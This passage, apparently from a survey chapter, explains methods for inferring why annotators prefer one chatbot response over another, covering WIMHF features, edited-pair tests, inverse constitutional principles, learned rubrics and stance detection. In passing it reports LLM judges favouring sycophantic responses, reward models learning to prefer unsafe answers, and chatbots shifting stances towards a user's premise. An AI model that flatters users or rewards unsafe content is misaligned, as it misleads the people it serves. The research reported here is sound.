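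The next step is to name the features. For each feature, a language model reads five pairs on which the feature has very high values and describes what distinguishes the two responses. It does this five times with different pairs. A second language model then judges, for each description, which response in each of 300 new pairs fits it better, or whether neither does. The fidelity of a description is the correlation between these judgements and the feature's actual values. Movva and colleagues keep the description with the highest fidelity and drop the feature if the correlation is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of features tested.

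Most descriptions scored well, but the minimum standard is low. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a description could pass with a correlation of about 0.18, which would account for only 3% of the variation in the feature. Movva and colleagues treat the descriptions as a starting point and recommend reading pairs with a range of values.

Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to the choices:

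P(A over B) = σ(α + β × feature value + γ × difference in word count)

Here σ is the logistic function, β is the weight of interest, and α allows for a tendency to choose whichever response is listed first. The regression takes one feature at a time and holds length constant, because length is known to influence choices in many datasets. Movva and colleagues note in the published version that this control is optional, and without it, features that resemble length emerge on their own. An analyst interested in people like Ruth should leave it out, since it removes the effect of length, which is what Ruth cared about.

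### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues distinguish between measurable and expressed preferences. A measurable preference is a feature that varies between the two responses, so annotators can choose based on it. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which response they chose. If both answers in every pair favoured rent control, support for rent control would not be measurable, and an annotator could compare a thousand pairs without revealing their view on it.

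A developer can tell which preferences a dataset could measure from the responses alone, before paying any annotators. PRISM and Community Alignment both told participants to start conversations guided by their values, but they collected different kinds of responses. PRISM sampled answers from 21 language models, which differ mainly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment had one model write four answers expressing diverse values, which differ more in content, such as whether they discuss social justice or give practical suggestions. An analyst who compared choices across the two datasets without knowing this could mistake a difference in the answers for a difference between the people.

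*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) objects that methods of this kind learn their features separately from the reward, so nothing guarantees that annotators care about them. In the Arena data, only 7 of the 22 features with reliable descriptions had a statistically significant relationship with the votes. In Community Alignment, 29 of 31 did, although that dataset is larger, so weaker effects can reach significance. The paper also objects that the weights are typically the same for every prompt. A joke may please someone who asks for a birthday message and annoy someone who asks about a medical symptom, but the regression gives jokes one average weight.

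### What the features predict

Movva and colleagues applied WIMHF to seven datasets. Six contain model responses (Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture). The seventh contains pairs of Reddit comments written by people, in which the preferred comment has at least twice as many upvotes as the other. The researchers removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics questions, because correctness may dominate those choices and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. The results therefore have little bearing on how often annotators choose an answer because it is right.

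The researchers used the AUC to measure how well the features predict people's choices. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns response A a higher probability in a comparison where people chose A than in one where they chose B, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. They compared the features with the full embeddings and with a reward model fine-tuned from a language model. The table covers the five datasets for which they report all three AUCs.

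| Dataset | 32 features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| *Average* | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

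On Arena, about four readable differences per pair predict the votes almost as well as a reward model does. On HH-RLHF, they miss most of what the reward model picks up. The autoencoder causes the smaller part of that loss, because even the full embeddings predict choices much less accurately than the reward model.

The next table gives some of the largest or most informative effects, in percentage points. Each figure is the average difference between a response's predicted chance of winning when it has more of the feature than its rival and its chance when it has less, with the difference in length held fixed. An effect of −31 means a response with the feature wins roughly 35% of the time against one of equal length without it.

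| Dataset | Feature | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Gives concrete suggestions without ethical or social critique | +36 |
| HH-RLHF | Complies with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
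| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

Each dataset has its own features, so to compare datasets, the researchers had a language model label a common set of features in 10,000 pairs from each. Several features had opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be chosen on Reddit and Arena but less likely on HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, but on PRISM it had the largest negative effect of any feature tested. Reddit users favoured a critical stance that emphasised harms, while Community Alignment annotators disliked it.

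Developers often mix such datasets for training, and the conflicting preferences may then cancel out or have unexpected effects. But the reversals don't show that Reddit users and PRISM participants have opposite tastes, because the two groups responded to different questions and chose between different kinds of answer. Someone might enjoy a joke on Reddit but find it out of place in a chatbot's answer about abortion.

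Three machine-learning researchers from outside the project rated 47 features that predicted choices in five of the datasets. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful, meaning the rater would explore the feature further to understand what people prefer. This suggests that the descriptions are clear and useful to researchers, but the raters could not know why the annotators chose as they did. Movva and colleagues looked for evidence of the annotators' reasons in their written explanations, which often mentioned the same features.

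### Weights for individual annotators

Community Alignment records who made each choice, so the weights can differ between people. Movva and colleagues first fit a separate regression for each annotator. These weights are noisy, so the researchers then assume that annotators' true weights on a feature follow a normal distribution. They estimate its mean and standard deviation, allowing for the error in each person's estimate, and call a feature subjective if the standard deviation is large.

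Annotators disagreed most about the use of paragraphs instead of lists. The feature's weight had a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42 across annotators, while no other feature's standard deviation exceeded 0.22. For a typical annotator, a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature lowers a response's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 41%. But the fitted normal distribution of weights extends well above zero, and the researchers estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. This estimate depends on the assumption of normality, so it would change if annotators fell into two distinct groups.

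The researchers also tested whether knowing a person's taste in formatting improves predictions. They fitted one set of weights to less active annotators, then adjusted only the weight on paragraphs for each of the others, using up to 16 of that person's conversations. The AUC on the person's remaining conversations rose by up to 1.1%. Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from personal weights in the same dataset, but learning a single weight on a feature chosen because people disagree about it takes less data than learning weights on several latent directions, as their model had to. The gain is still small, given that paragraphs are the most divisive feature in the dataset.

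A practical advantage is that the developer can choose what to personalise. If Omar likes paragraphs and dislikes arguments against rent control, a chatbot could learn to write in paragraphs for him without also leaving out those arguments.

### Relabelling the Arena votes

On Arena, three of the five features with the largest effects were potentially unsafe. The strongest was the preference against refusals. The researchers read pairs with high values of this feature and found that one response typically refused a toxic request correctly, while the response voters chose often contained unsafe content. Arena users vote on answers to their own prompts, so many of these voters had asked for the content themselves.

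Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of the pairs with the strongest values of the feature, then trained reward models on the altered data and tested them on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The model trained on the original votes scored 8.9% on safety, where guessing would score 25%, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. The model trained after 1,000 swaps scored 46.2% on safety, and scores on the rest of the benchmark didn't change significantly.

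The same swaps changed the chatbot ranking based on Arena votes. Sixteen of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112, enough to overtake Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The experiment shows that these votes influenced the reward model and that WIMHF can find them. It doesn't show why the voters disliked refusals. They may have wanted the content, resented being lectured or found the refusals useless. The relabelled data also no longer record what people chose, which matters if the developer later wants to study the voters' reasons.

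### Whether a predictive feature is a cause

In a footnote, Movva and colleagues say that they can't be sure their features affect people's preferences, and that a model can learn to reward a feature whether or not it caused those preferences. A correlation is therefore useful for an audit, but it can mislead about annotators' reasons. For example, answers that emphasised sustainability did badly on Community Alignment, apparently because the topic was irrelevant to the questions.

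Further analysis can rule out some confounders. One unsafe preference on Arena was against responses that avoided sexual content, and its effect did not change when the researchers excluded every pair with an explicit refusal. When they entered each dataset's ten strongest features into one regression, 47 of the 50 features across five datasets remained significant. These checks work only for features that have already been identified.

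Wojtowicz and colleagues limit the search to reasons that people might plausibly have. A language model lists reasons for choosing each of two options, then groups the reasons from many pairs into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as emotional depth for films. The system finds the direction in the embeddings that corresponds to each dimension and fits a person's preferences only along those directions. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, these directions predicted new choices better than randomly chosen ones.

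The approach would exclude irrelevant differences, such as the colour of a coffee cup, but also real influences that nobody would give as a reason, such as a response's opening words. The dimensions captured less of the variation between chatbot responses (about 6%) than between dilemmas, films or wines (14–17%).

### Testing edited pairs

A more direct test is to change one feature of a response, hold everything else fixed and see whether the preference changes. Researchers have mostly done this with reward models, which can score thousands of edited responses cheaply. A language model usually edits the responses, following an instruction such as "make the tone negative and change nothing else."

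The difficulty is that the editor changes other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated this with film reviews by testing whether a reward model cares if a review starts with a vowel, which it presumably shouldn't. They added typos only to the reviews that did. When GPT-4o rewrote a review to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos. The researchers' solution was to have it rewrite the result once more to restore the vowel. One review received these scores:

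| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer, zero, because neither has typos. RATE averages the second comparison over many responses. The estimate is unbiased if the editor's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the edit and their effect on the reward simply adds to the feature's.

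When Reber and colleagues applied RATE to leading reward models, they found much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of long and short responses did. They suggest that the well-known bias of reward models towards length may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. However, length is a hard case for RATE because an editor has to invent material to lengthen a response and delete material to shorten one, so its unintended changes could easily depend on the direction. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) acknowledges that language models can only approximate perfect edits of this kind.

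In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran the test on people as well as models. They used RATE's double rewriting to make 100 pairs for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models and three LLM judges.

People were slightly less likely to choose the response with more of the feature (average correlation −0.12), while a strong reward model tended to favour it (+0.36). Across all the features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The LLM judges preferred the sycophantic response about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A researcher who inferred annotators' preferences by testing edited pairs only on a model would often have been wrong.

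The study also compared the edited pairs with ordinary training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response used jargon, annotators chose that response 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time. In the edited pairs, people's choices correlated less with jargon than in the training data, and substantially more with lists. The correlation for jargon would be expected to fall if jargon in the training data often accompanied something else that annotators valued, such as expertise. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature may also make it more noticeable. If so, an edited pair can exaggerate how much the feature mattered in the original comparisons, where annotators might have overlooked it.

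Work from 2026 combines edited pairs with automatic feature discovery, but in reward models. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a system that proposes explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs, then tests them with edited responses and discards those that fail. Six candidate biases remained, including cues that make a response look more complete or professional without improving it. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trains a sparse autoencoder in which chosen features represent named attributes such as length and confidence. Edited responses fix each feature's direction, and a separate training term absorbs changes common to all the edits so that they don't count as part of the attribute.

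Liu and colleagues then reduce the reward model's dependence on whichever attributes most influence its scores in a new dataset. This raised the accuracy of five reward models by an average of 18 points on a test set of Arena comparisons in which style conflicts with the preferred response. One model improved from 20% to 56%. Its original accuracy was far below chance, so style had been biasing it towards the responses that people rejected.

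None of these tests measures a particular annotator's reasons. The participants in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study could judge at most three pairs per feature, and they had not made the choices in the training data.

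## Written principles and rubrics inferred from choices

WIMHF finds features numerically and then puts them into words. Other methods use words from the start. A language model reads a recorded choice and proposes a rule, called a principle, that would explain it, such as "select the more polite response". People can read and edit a short list of principles, which they can't do with a reward model. Such a list can also look like a statement of what the annotators were thinking.

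### Inverse Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, starts from a written list of principles (a constitution) and has a language model judge responses by it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the choices and look for the list. They want the list c that maximises

agreement(recorded choices, choices that language model M makes when given c)

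where c contains at most n principles. Agreement is the percentage of comparisons on which the two sets of choices match. The limit, usually five principles, forces the list to compress the dataset. M is part of the objective, so a list is good or bad only relative to the model that reads it. The algorithm has five steps:

1. **Generate.** A language model sees a pair of responses, learns which one the annotator selected, and proposes several rules of up to ten words each. It does this with two prompts, because a single prompt rarely produced both flattering and unflattering rules. One of the prompts says that the annotator was looking for bad responses.
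2. **Cluster.** K-means groups rules with similar embeddings.
3. **Deduplicate.** The algorithm draws one rule at random from each cluster.
4. **Test.** For each rule and each pair, a language model decides which response the rule favours or whether the rule is irrelevant. The algorithm counts how often each rule matches the recorded choice.
5. **Filter.** The algorithm drops rules that don't help and rules that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by right votes minus wrong votes and keeps the top n.

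This ranking favours broad rules. A rule that is right 40 times and wrong 20 times ranks above one that is right 12 times and never wrong.

Testing is necessary because a rule can distinguish between the two responses in many pairs without predicting which one people prefer. *PReMISE* (2026) gives the example of length, which may differ in most pairs even though people prefer the longer response only about half the time. When Findeis and colleagues replaced the last two steps with a random draw from the clusters, accuracy on one of their datasets fell from 87% to 52%.

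### Recovering known rules

The researchers built that dataset and two others from rules they chose themselves, with ten pairs for each of three rules. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced the choices, averaged over six runs.

| Rules behind the choices | Without principles | With inferred principles |
|---|---|---|
| Cats over dogs, green over blue, lemon over raspberry ice cream | 38% | 87% |
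| Truthful, helpful and polite answers | 100% | 92% |
| The same, with every choice reversed | 0% | 84% |

The inferred principles clearly carry information about the choices, although the researchers tested each list on the same 30 pairs that had produced it.

The most accurate list for the first dataset mentions lemon ice cream, cats and the colour blue, although the stated rule was to prefer green. If the recorded choices had favoured green, a list that favoured blue would have got all ten colour pairs wrong and scored at most 67%. The best run reached 97%, so the recorded choices almost certainly favoured blue, and the paper's description probably has the two colours reversed.

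Some lists also contain rules that nobody planted in the data. One list includes rules favouring "a humorous pet-owner interaction" and a colour's versatility, presumably because these features happened to appear alongside the cats and the blue T-shirts.

### Reconstructing people's choices

To study human choices, Findeis and colleagues used AlpacaEval, a dataset of 648 comparisons, each judged by four people. They inferred principles from 65 comparisons and tested them on another 65. GPT-4o matched the majority's choice 68% of the time with the principles and 73% without them, so the 68% is not evidence for the principles.

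To remove this advantage, the researchers reversed every choice. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 27% without principles and rose to 66% with them, but always picking the opposite of what GPT-4o preferred would have scored 72%. The researchers suggest that a few contrary principles may lead the model to adopt an "opposite persona" and pick the worse response even where no principle applies. If so, the details of the five principles explain little of the result.

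Lists of principles for individuals and groups rest on even less data. For two Chatbot Arena users with 12 and 9 recorded choices, personal principles raised accuracy from 83% to 93% and from 89% to 94%. These gains average about one more correct choice for the first user and half a choice for the second, and no choices were held out for testing. One of the first user's lists includes avoiding anachronisms and giving context about the word "plagiarism". These principles describe particular answers better than they describe a person.

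The researchers also studied 30 PRISM comparisons in which people born in one region had preferred Mistral-7b's answer. Predictions based on principles inferred from these choices matched 77% of them, compared with 58% for predictions made without principles. The principles mostly recommended concise answers, but because every preferred answer came from Mistral-7b, they may only describe how that model writes.

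In a larger study, researchers used the method to look for biases. They generated 400 candidate principles, picked out those that suggested a bias and tested them on about 13,000 choices. Selecting the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57% of choices on Chatbot Arena and 58% on PRISM. Selecting the response that puts neutrality above information matched 41% on Arena and 58% on PRISM.

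The word "overly" probably comes from the prompt that asked for bad traits. An annotator who wanted more detail would make the same choices but describe them differently.

### Discoverer, annotator model and executor

A list of principles doesn't say what to do when two of them conflict. Clifford and colleagues therefore divide the process into three roles:

- The **discoverer** is a language model that proposes principles from recorded choices.
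- The **annotator model** decides whether each principle favours response A, favours response B or doesn't apply. It is a language model, not one of the people who made the choices.
- The **executor** combines the principles into a verdict on each pair.

In Inverse Constitutional AI, the executor is an LLM judge that reads the whole list of principles. It has no fixed rule for resolving conflicts between them and can apply preferences that aren't on the list. Other executors use only the annotator model's votes, so anyone can check how they reached a verdict. Majority vote counts every applicable principle equally, while priority vote follows the applicable principle that was most accurate on the training data.

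Take the first comparison that Ruth and Omar made, between a short answer in favour of rent control and a longer one that adds criticism. Suppose the discoverer has found three principles:

| Principle: select the response that… | Training accuracy | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| is more concise | 64% | Short |
| considers more than one side | 58% | Long |
| gives more specific detail | 57% | Long |

The same written list can lead to different choices, depending on how it is applied. Majority vote selects the long answer by two votes to one, while priority vote selects the short one, as Ruth and Omar did. An LLM judge could select either, depending on how much weight it gives to balance. A different annotator model might also classify the second principle as not applying to such a simple question, which would leave a tie. Clifford and colleagues break ties in favour of the response listed first.

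They measured how much this matters using six language models on each of three datasets, AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena. For each of the 18 pairs of model and dataset, they built a list of up to 30 principles by repeatedly adding the one that most improved the majority vote on the training data. The table gives average results on held-out comparisons. "Refined" principles come from an improved discovery procedure.

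| Executor | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, refined | Agreement with LLM judge, original | Agreement with LLM judge, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |
| Boosted trees | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |

With the original principles, the LLM judge and majority vote disagree on about 27% of comparisons. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, and their accuracies imply that only the judge is right on about 15% of all comparisons and only majority vote on about 11%. The judge corrects some of the majority's mistakes but also makes errors where the majority is right, so it is following a different rule, part of which isn't in the list of principles.

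Decision trees could in theory learn any way of combining the votes, but they do worst. A tree checks one principle at a time, and Clifford and colleagues prove that it would need at least 32,768 endpoints to reproduce a majority vote among 31 principles. It needs only 63 to reproduce a priority rule. Researchers keep trees small to make them readable and to avoid fitting noise, which makes the trees more likely to learn priority rules.

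The principles can fit noise too. In one AlpacaEval run, the median principle on the list was 100% accurate on the training data but applied to only 0.4% of it, or about two comparisons. On new comparisons, the median accuracy was about 60%.

The votes depend on which model casts them. When two models applied the same original principle to the same pair, they agreed 83% of the time on whether it was relevant. When both labelled it relevant, they agreed 72% of the time on which response it favoured. A model that repeated the task agreed with its own earlier votes 81% of the time, so much of the disagreement between models is ordinary inconsistency. The remaining gap suggests that the models interpret the same principle differently.

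### What refinement does

The improved procedure, ICAI+, changes only the discovery step. It tests each candidate principle on up to 100 training comparisons and discards it early if it rarely applies or its accuracy is too low, typically below 55%. If accuracy is in a middle range, typically 55% to 65%, the discoverer is given comparisons where the principle worked and where it failed, and rewrites it. The new version joins the pool of candidates and has to pass the same tests.

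Rewriting often adds an exception. One refined principle favours concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". In the rent-control example, the third principle might become "gives more specific detail, unless a brief answer is enough". If the annotator model judges that a brief answer is enough, it no longer votes for the long answer on this principle, and the vote is tied at one each. If the rewritten principle instead favours the brief answer in such cases, the short answer wins by two votes to one, and majority vote and priority vote agree. The exception moves a decision from the executor into the text, where people can read it. The list still describes Omar's reasons no more accurately, because his choice had nothing to do with brevity.

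Refinement raised majority-vote accuracy by about four points but LLM-judge accuracy by only one. In a separate comparison of ten-principle lists, lists of rewritten principles did significantly better than lists of principles that had passed the tests unchanged, so the gain doesn't come only from discarding bad candidates.

Different models didn't agree much more about the refined principles. Agreement on which response a principle favours rose from 72% to 73%, while agreement on whether it applies fell from 83% to 81%. Exceptions leave the executor less to decide but give the annotator model more text to interpret.

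### Rubrics learned from choices

A rubric is a set of written criteria for judging responses, sometimes with weights. It often covers a single prompt, while principles usually cover a whole dataset, but the two overlap. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) derives criteria from individual choices and then compresses them into a small general set that replaces the numerical parameters in a reward model.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write a new rubric for each request. The requests are for long research reports that AI systems write after searching for sources. Sixteen annotators with at least a master's degree compared pairs of reports for 5,651 requests. At least three of them judged each pair, and the majority decided which report won.

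The rubric generator reads only the request. It writes about 13 criteria, with weights from 5 for essentials down to −2 for serious errors. An LLM judge rates how well each report fits each criterion, and the report's score is

score = sum of (weight × rating) / sum of weights

During training, the generator gets +1 if its rubric scores the winning report higher and −1 if it doesn't. A language model also awards 0 to 4 points for how well designed the rubric looks, and a badly formatted rubric loses a point. The table shows how often different rubrics picked the winning report on held-out requests. Every row but the first uses Qwen3-30B-A3B as the generator.

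| Source of the rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| General rubric written by people | 48.8% |
| Prompting the generator, without training | 58.5% |
| Training on a language model's opinion of the rubric | 61.5% |
| Training on annotators' choices | 64.8% |
| Training on both | 65.7% |

The annotators' choices add about four points to what the generator achieves without them. With roughly 565 held-out requests, each figure has a standard error of about two points. Most of the improvement over chance therefore comes from standards that language models already apply to reports, so a criterion's presence in a learned rubric is weak evidence that the annotators cared about it.

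The generator may have more room to improve than Lv and colleagues suggest. They argue that 71.4%, the rate at which two annotators agree, is a practical upper bound on accuracy, but the generator has to predict the majority's choice, which is easier than predicting one person's. All three annotators agreed on 57.8% of pairs, so the average annotator sided with the majority about 86% of the time, partly because their own vote counted towards it.

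The project also collected evidence about annotators' reasons. Annotators were instructed to consider, in order of priority, whether a report answered the request and how useful, complete and coherent it was. They also had to write one to three sentences giving the main reason for each choice. Lv and colleagues used these justifications to audit the data, not to train the generator. They did not compare the learned rubrics with the justifications or the instructions.

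The three accounts could easily differ. For example, an annotator might reject a report because it contradicts itself about a date. The generator does not receive the reports as input, so it can produce a general criterion about consistency but cannot identify the contradiction that decided the choice.

The weights are also doubtful because the score is a weighted average, whereas the annotators were told to judge each report as a whole and to settle conflicts by a priority order. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that researchers can rank two criteria in the wrong order of importance if they assume too simple a model of how people combine criteria and some kinds of case are over-represented in the data.

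### Comparisons with rubrics written by people

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares generated rubrics with human ones. Experts wrote criteria for 1,147 comparisons after reading only the prompt. Five automatic methods reproduced between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the criteria the methods generated matched nothing the experts had written.

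The language model DeepSeek-v3.2 picked the preferred response 58% of the time with rubrics it had generated and 85% of the time with the experts' rubrics. In one case, the user asked for code to convert every possible database query from one language to another. The experts' rubric required the response to admit that this was unrealistic, while the generated rubric required particular programming tools and so favoured a response that falsely claimed to handle every query. The gap may be smaller on ordinary data, because the benchmark consists of hard cases, including many in which the rejected response is longer or better formatted.

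An LLM judge can fail to follow criteria even when they are good. In one case, a judge identified that a response failed an essential requirement in the experts' rubric, but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better.

How the judge applies the criteria may matter as much as the criteria themselves. In tests on preferences between pieces of code, *CriterAlign* (2026) found that scoring each response separately against generated rubrics predicted 47.5% to 50.3% of choices, which is no better than guessing. A different rubric method, modified to compare the two responses directly on each criterion, reached 61.8%, only 1.4 points better than a judge with no rubric.

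*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) scored the same responses with generated rubrics and with expert-written ones, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed. Its own method for generating rubrics uses no human choices. Among other checks, the method looks for criteria that a stronger model's responses meet more often than a weaker model's. Its rankings agreed with those from the expert rubrics 9% better than the best alternative's did. The alternatives included Lv and colleagues' generator and OpenRubrics, which also learns from preferences.

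A rubric can produce rankings similar to experts' even if none of its criteria were inferred from annotators' choices. Similar rankings also don't show that two rubrics contain similar criteria, because different criteria can favour the same responses.

Neither benchmark tests whether a learned rubric recovers the criteria that annotators used. The experts in *RubricBench* wrote their rubrics after the original annotators had chosen, so a generated criterion that matches none of the experts' could still have motivated an annotator's choice. A direct test would learn rubrics from annotators' choices and compare them with the same annotators' instructions and written justifications, both of which Lv and colleagues collected.

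### What reconstruction accuracy supports

Very different lists can predict the same choices about equally well. Clifford and colleagues ran the original method on PRISM with two language models and obtained lists that predicted 65.7% and 66.0% of held-out choices. DeepSeek v3.1's list favours responses that show understanding of the user's concern, focus on relationships and fully embody a character. GPT-4o mini's list favours responses that invite the user to say more, give practical advice about cash flow and avoid mentioning past recipe failures. Depending on which list they read, an auditor might conclude that PRISM participants want empathy or practical help. The researchers chose these two runs for their similar accuracy, so the example doesn't show how often such differences occur.

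Two explanations are likely. The principles on both lists may fit the same choices, as brevity and support for rent control do in Ruth and Omar's first comparison. Or the LLM judge may be supplying most of the accuracy itself, in which case neither list explains much. A researcher could distinguish these by running the same judge with no list, and again with a list inferred from unrelated data. If accuracy barely falls, most of it comes from the judge rather than the list.

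If accuracy falls, the researcher has shown that the list helps a particular executor predict choices, which is the weakest of the four claims about a reason. That can be enough for an audit, as with WIMHF's features. Findeis and colleagues say their method cannot show which principles annotators used, and their software displays a warning about this whenever it produces a list.

Going further would take edited pairs, or showing annotators the inferred principle and letting them correct it.

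## Values, beliefs and stances inferred from choices

A principle such as "select the answer that supports rent control" summarises an annotator's choices. Explaining those choices by the annotator's politics requires a further inference from the text to what the person thinks and cares about.

A value is a standard by which a person justifies opinions and actions, such as fairness or thrift. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) adds that people rank their values, and that this ranking guides their actions. A belief is something a person takes to be true, for example that rent control shrinks the supply of housing. A stance is a position for, against or neutral towards a stated target. It usually depends on both values and beliefs, as Omar's support for rent control does. A taste in style, such as Ruth's preference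 for short answers, concerns only how an answer is written.

### Detecting the stance of a response

Stance detection means labelling the position that a text takes towards a target, which may be a person, a policy or a claim. The usual labels are favour, against and neutral, and neutral often includes texts that don't address the target. Stance differs from tone. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which sounds negative but supports the policy. The label also depends on the target, since an answer can defend rent control but attack the mayor's version of it.

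Researchers can classify stance by training a model on labelled examples or by giving an LLM judge the text, the target and a definition of each label. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. On 3,006 short English texts, GPT-5.6 matched the dataset's labels 78.5% of the time, and a much smaller model trained for the task matched them 79.3% of the time. On 2,584 Chinese conversations, where the stance of a reply can depend on earlier turns, GPT-5.6 reached 74.7% and the trained model 61.0%. Of GPT-5.6's roughly 655 errors on the conversations, only 35 confused favour with against, and nearly all the others involved the neutral label.

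Chatbot answers tend to be longer and more hedged. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) labelled 500 of them by hand on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", plus a label for refusals. They then tested how well 13 language models matched these labels. The best model had a macro F1 of 0.77 (an accuracy measure that weights each label equally and has a maximum of 1). Its score rose to 0.88 when the researchers merged the "only" and "mostly" labels on each side, and it almost never mistook a pro answer for a con one.

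*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs et al., 2026) compared three LLM judges with three people on 200 open-ended political answers. The judges' median rating fell on the same side of neutral as the people's median for 80.5% of answers. Pairs of people agreed on the side only 75.9% of the time, so many answers were evidently hard to place. All 200 answers came from open-weight models. On answers from three closed-source models, pairs of judges agreed on the side just 40% to 58% of the time, compared with 70% to 78% on answers from open-weight models.

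Other checks of judges against people gave widely varying results. In Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), *Whose Side Are You On?*, human reviewers accepted a judge's label for 31 of 35 replies to politicians' posts and for 28 of 35 comments accompanying a quoted post. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.63 between judges' and people's ratings of 100 answers from the condition where the judges agreed least.

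Judges often agree more than this. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same label to 93.9% of answers. But judges that agree can still share a bias. The three judges in *PoliticsBench* (2026) agreed closely, yet did not rate a deliberately balanced answer as exactly neutral.

### From the text's stance to the person's

Suppose an annotator compares two answers to the question "Should we tax carbon emissions?" A researcher who wants to infer the annotator's politics might reason as follows:

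1. Response A supports a carbon tax.
2. Response B opposes it.
3. The annotator chose A.
4. Nothing else about the pair explains the choice.
5. Therefore, the annotator supports a carbon tax.

Errors in the stance labels weaken the argument. If a judge labels each answer's stance correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent, both labels are correct for only 64% of pairs. Correct labels can also mislead if the user asked for a one-sided text. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, argues that the stance of an essay written on request mostly reflects compliance with the request. An annotator who opposes a tax could still choose the essay that defends it because the user asked for a defense.

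In ordinary preference data, the two responses rarely take opposite sides. *Value Drifts* (2025) estimated the stances of responses in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and found only minor differences between the chosen and the rejected ones. Most pairs differed mainly in length, tone or writing style. This may be partly because chatbots tend to adapt to the user. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked models about the same issues with premises that favoured opposite sides, the answers shifted towards the premise, differing by an average of 1.14 points on a five-point scale. If a user asks how a carbon tax would save the planet, the responses may both lean in favour, leaving the annotator no opposing answer to reject.

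The safest premise is that the annotator chose A, because the dataset records that choice. The record doesn't show that they would choose A again, since people often change their answers when they repeat a comparison.

The claim that nothing else explains the choice is the hardest to defend. Suppose responses A and B are equally long and polite. A explains that a carbon tax leads firms to cut emissions wherever this is cheapest. B warns about fuel bills but also falsely states that no country has taxed carbon. An opponent of the tax who notices the error may well choose A.

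Under the Bradley–Terry model, one such choice reveals little about an annotator's stance. Suppose the error gives A an advantage of 1.5 with every annotator, and each annotator's stance adds 0.5 in favour of the answer they agree with. For supporters of the tax, the gap is then 2, and they choose A 88% of the time. For opponents, the gap is 1, and they choose A 73% of the time. If half of all annotators support the tax, the probability that someone who chose A is a supporter is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.73), or about 55%, compared with 50% before the choice.

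A better design varies quality and stance separately. The researcher could write a careful and a careless answer for each side, then pair careful support with careless opposition and careless support with careful opposition. With the same numbers as before, annotators would choose the supporting answer at these rates:

| Pair | Supporters of the tax | Opponents of the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting answer is better by 1.5 | 88% | 73% |
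| Opposing answer is better by 1.5 | 27% | 12% |
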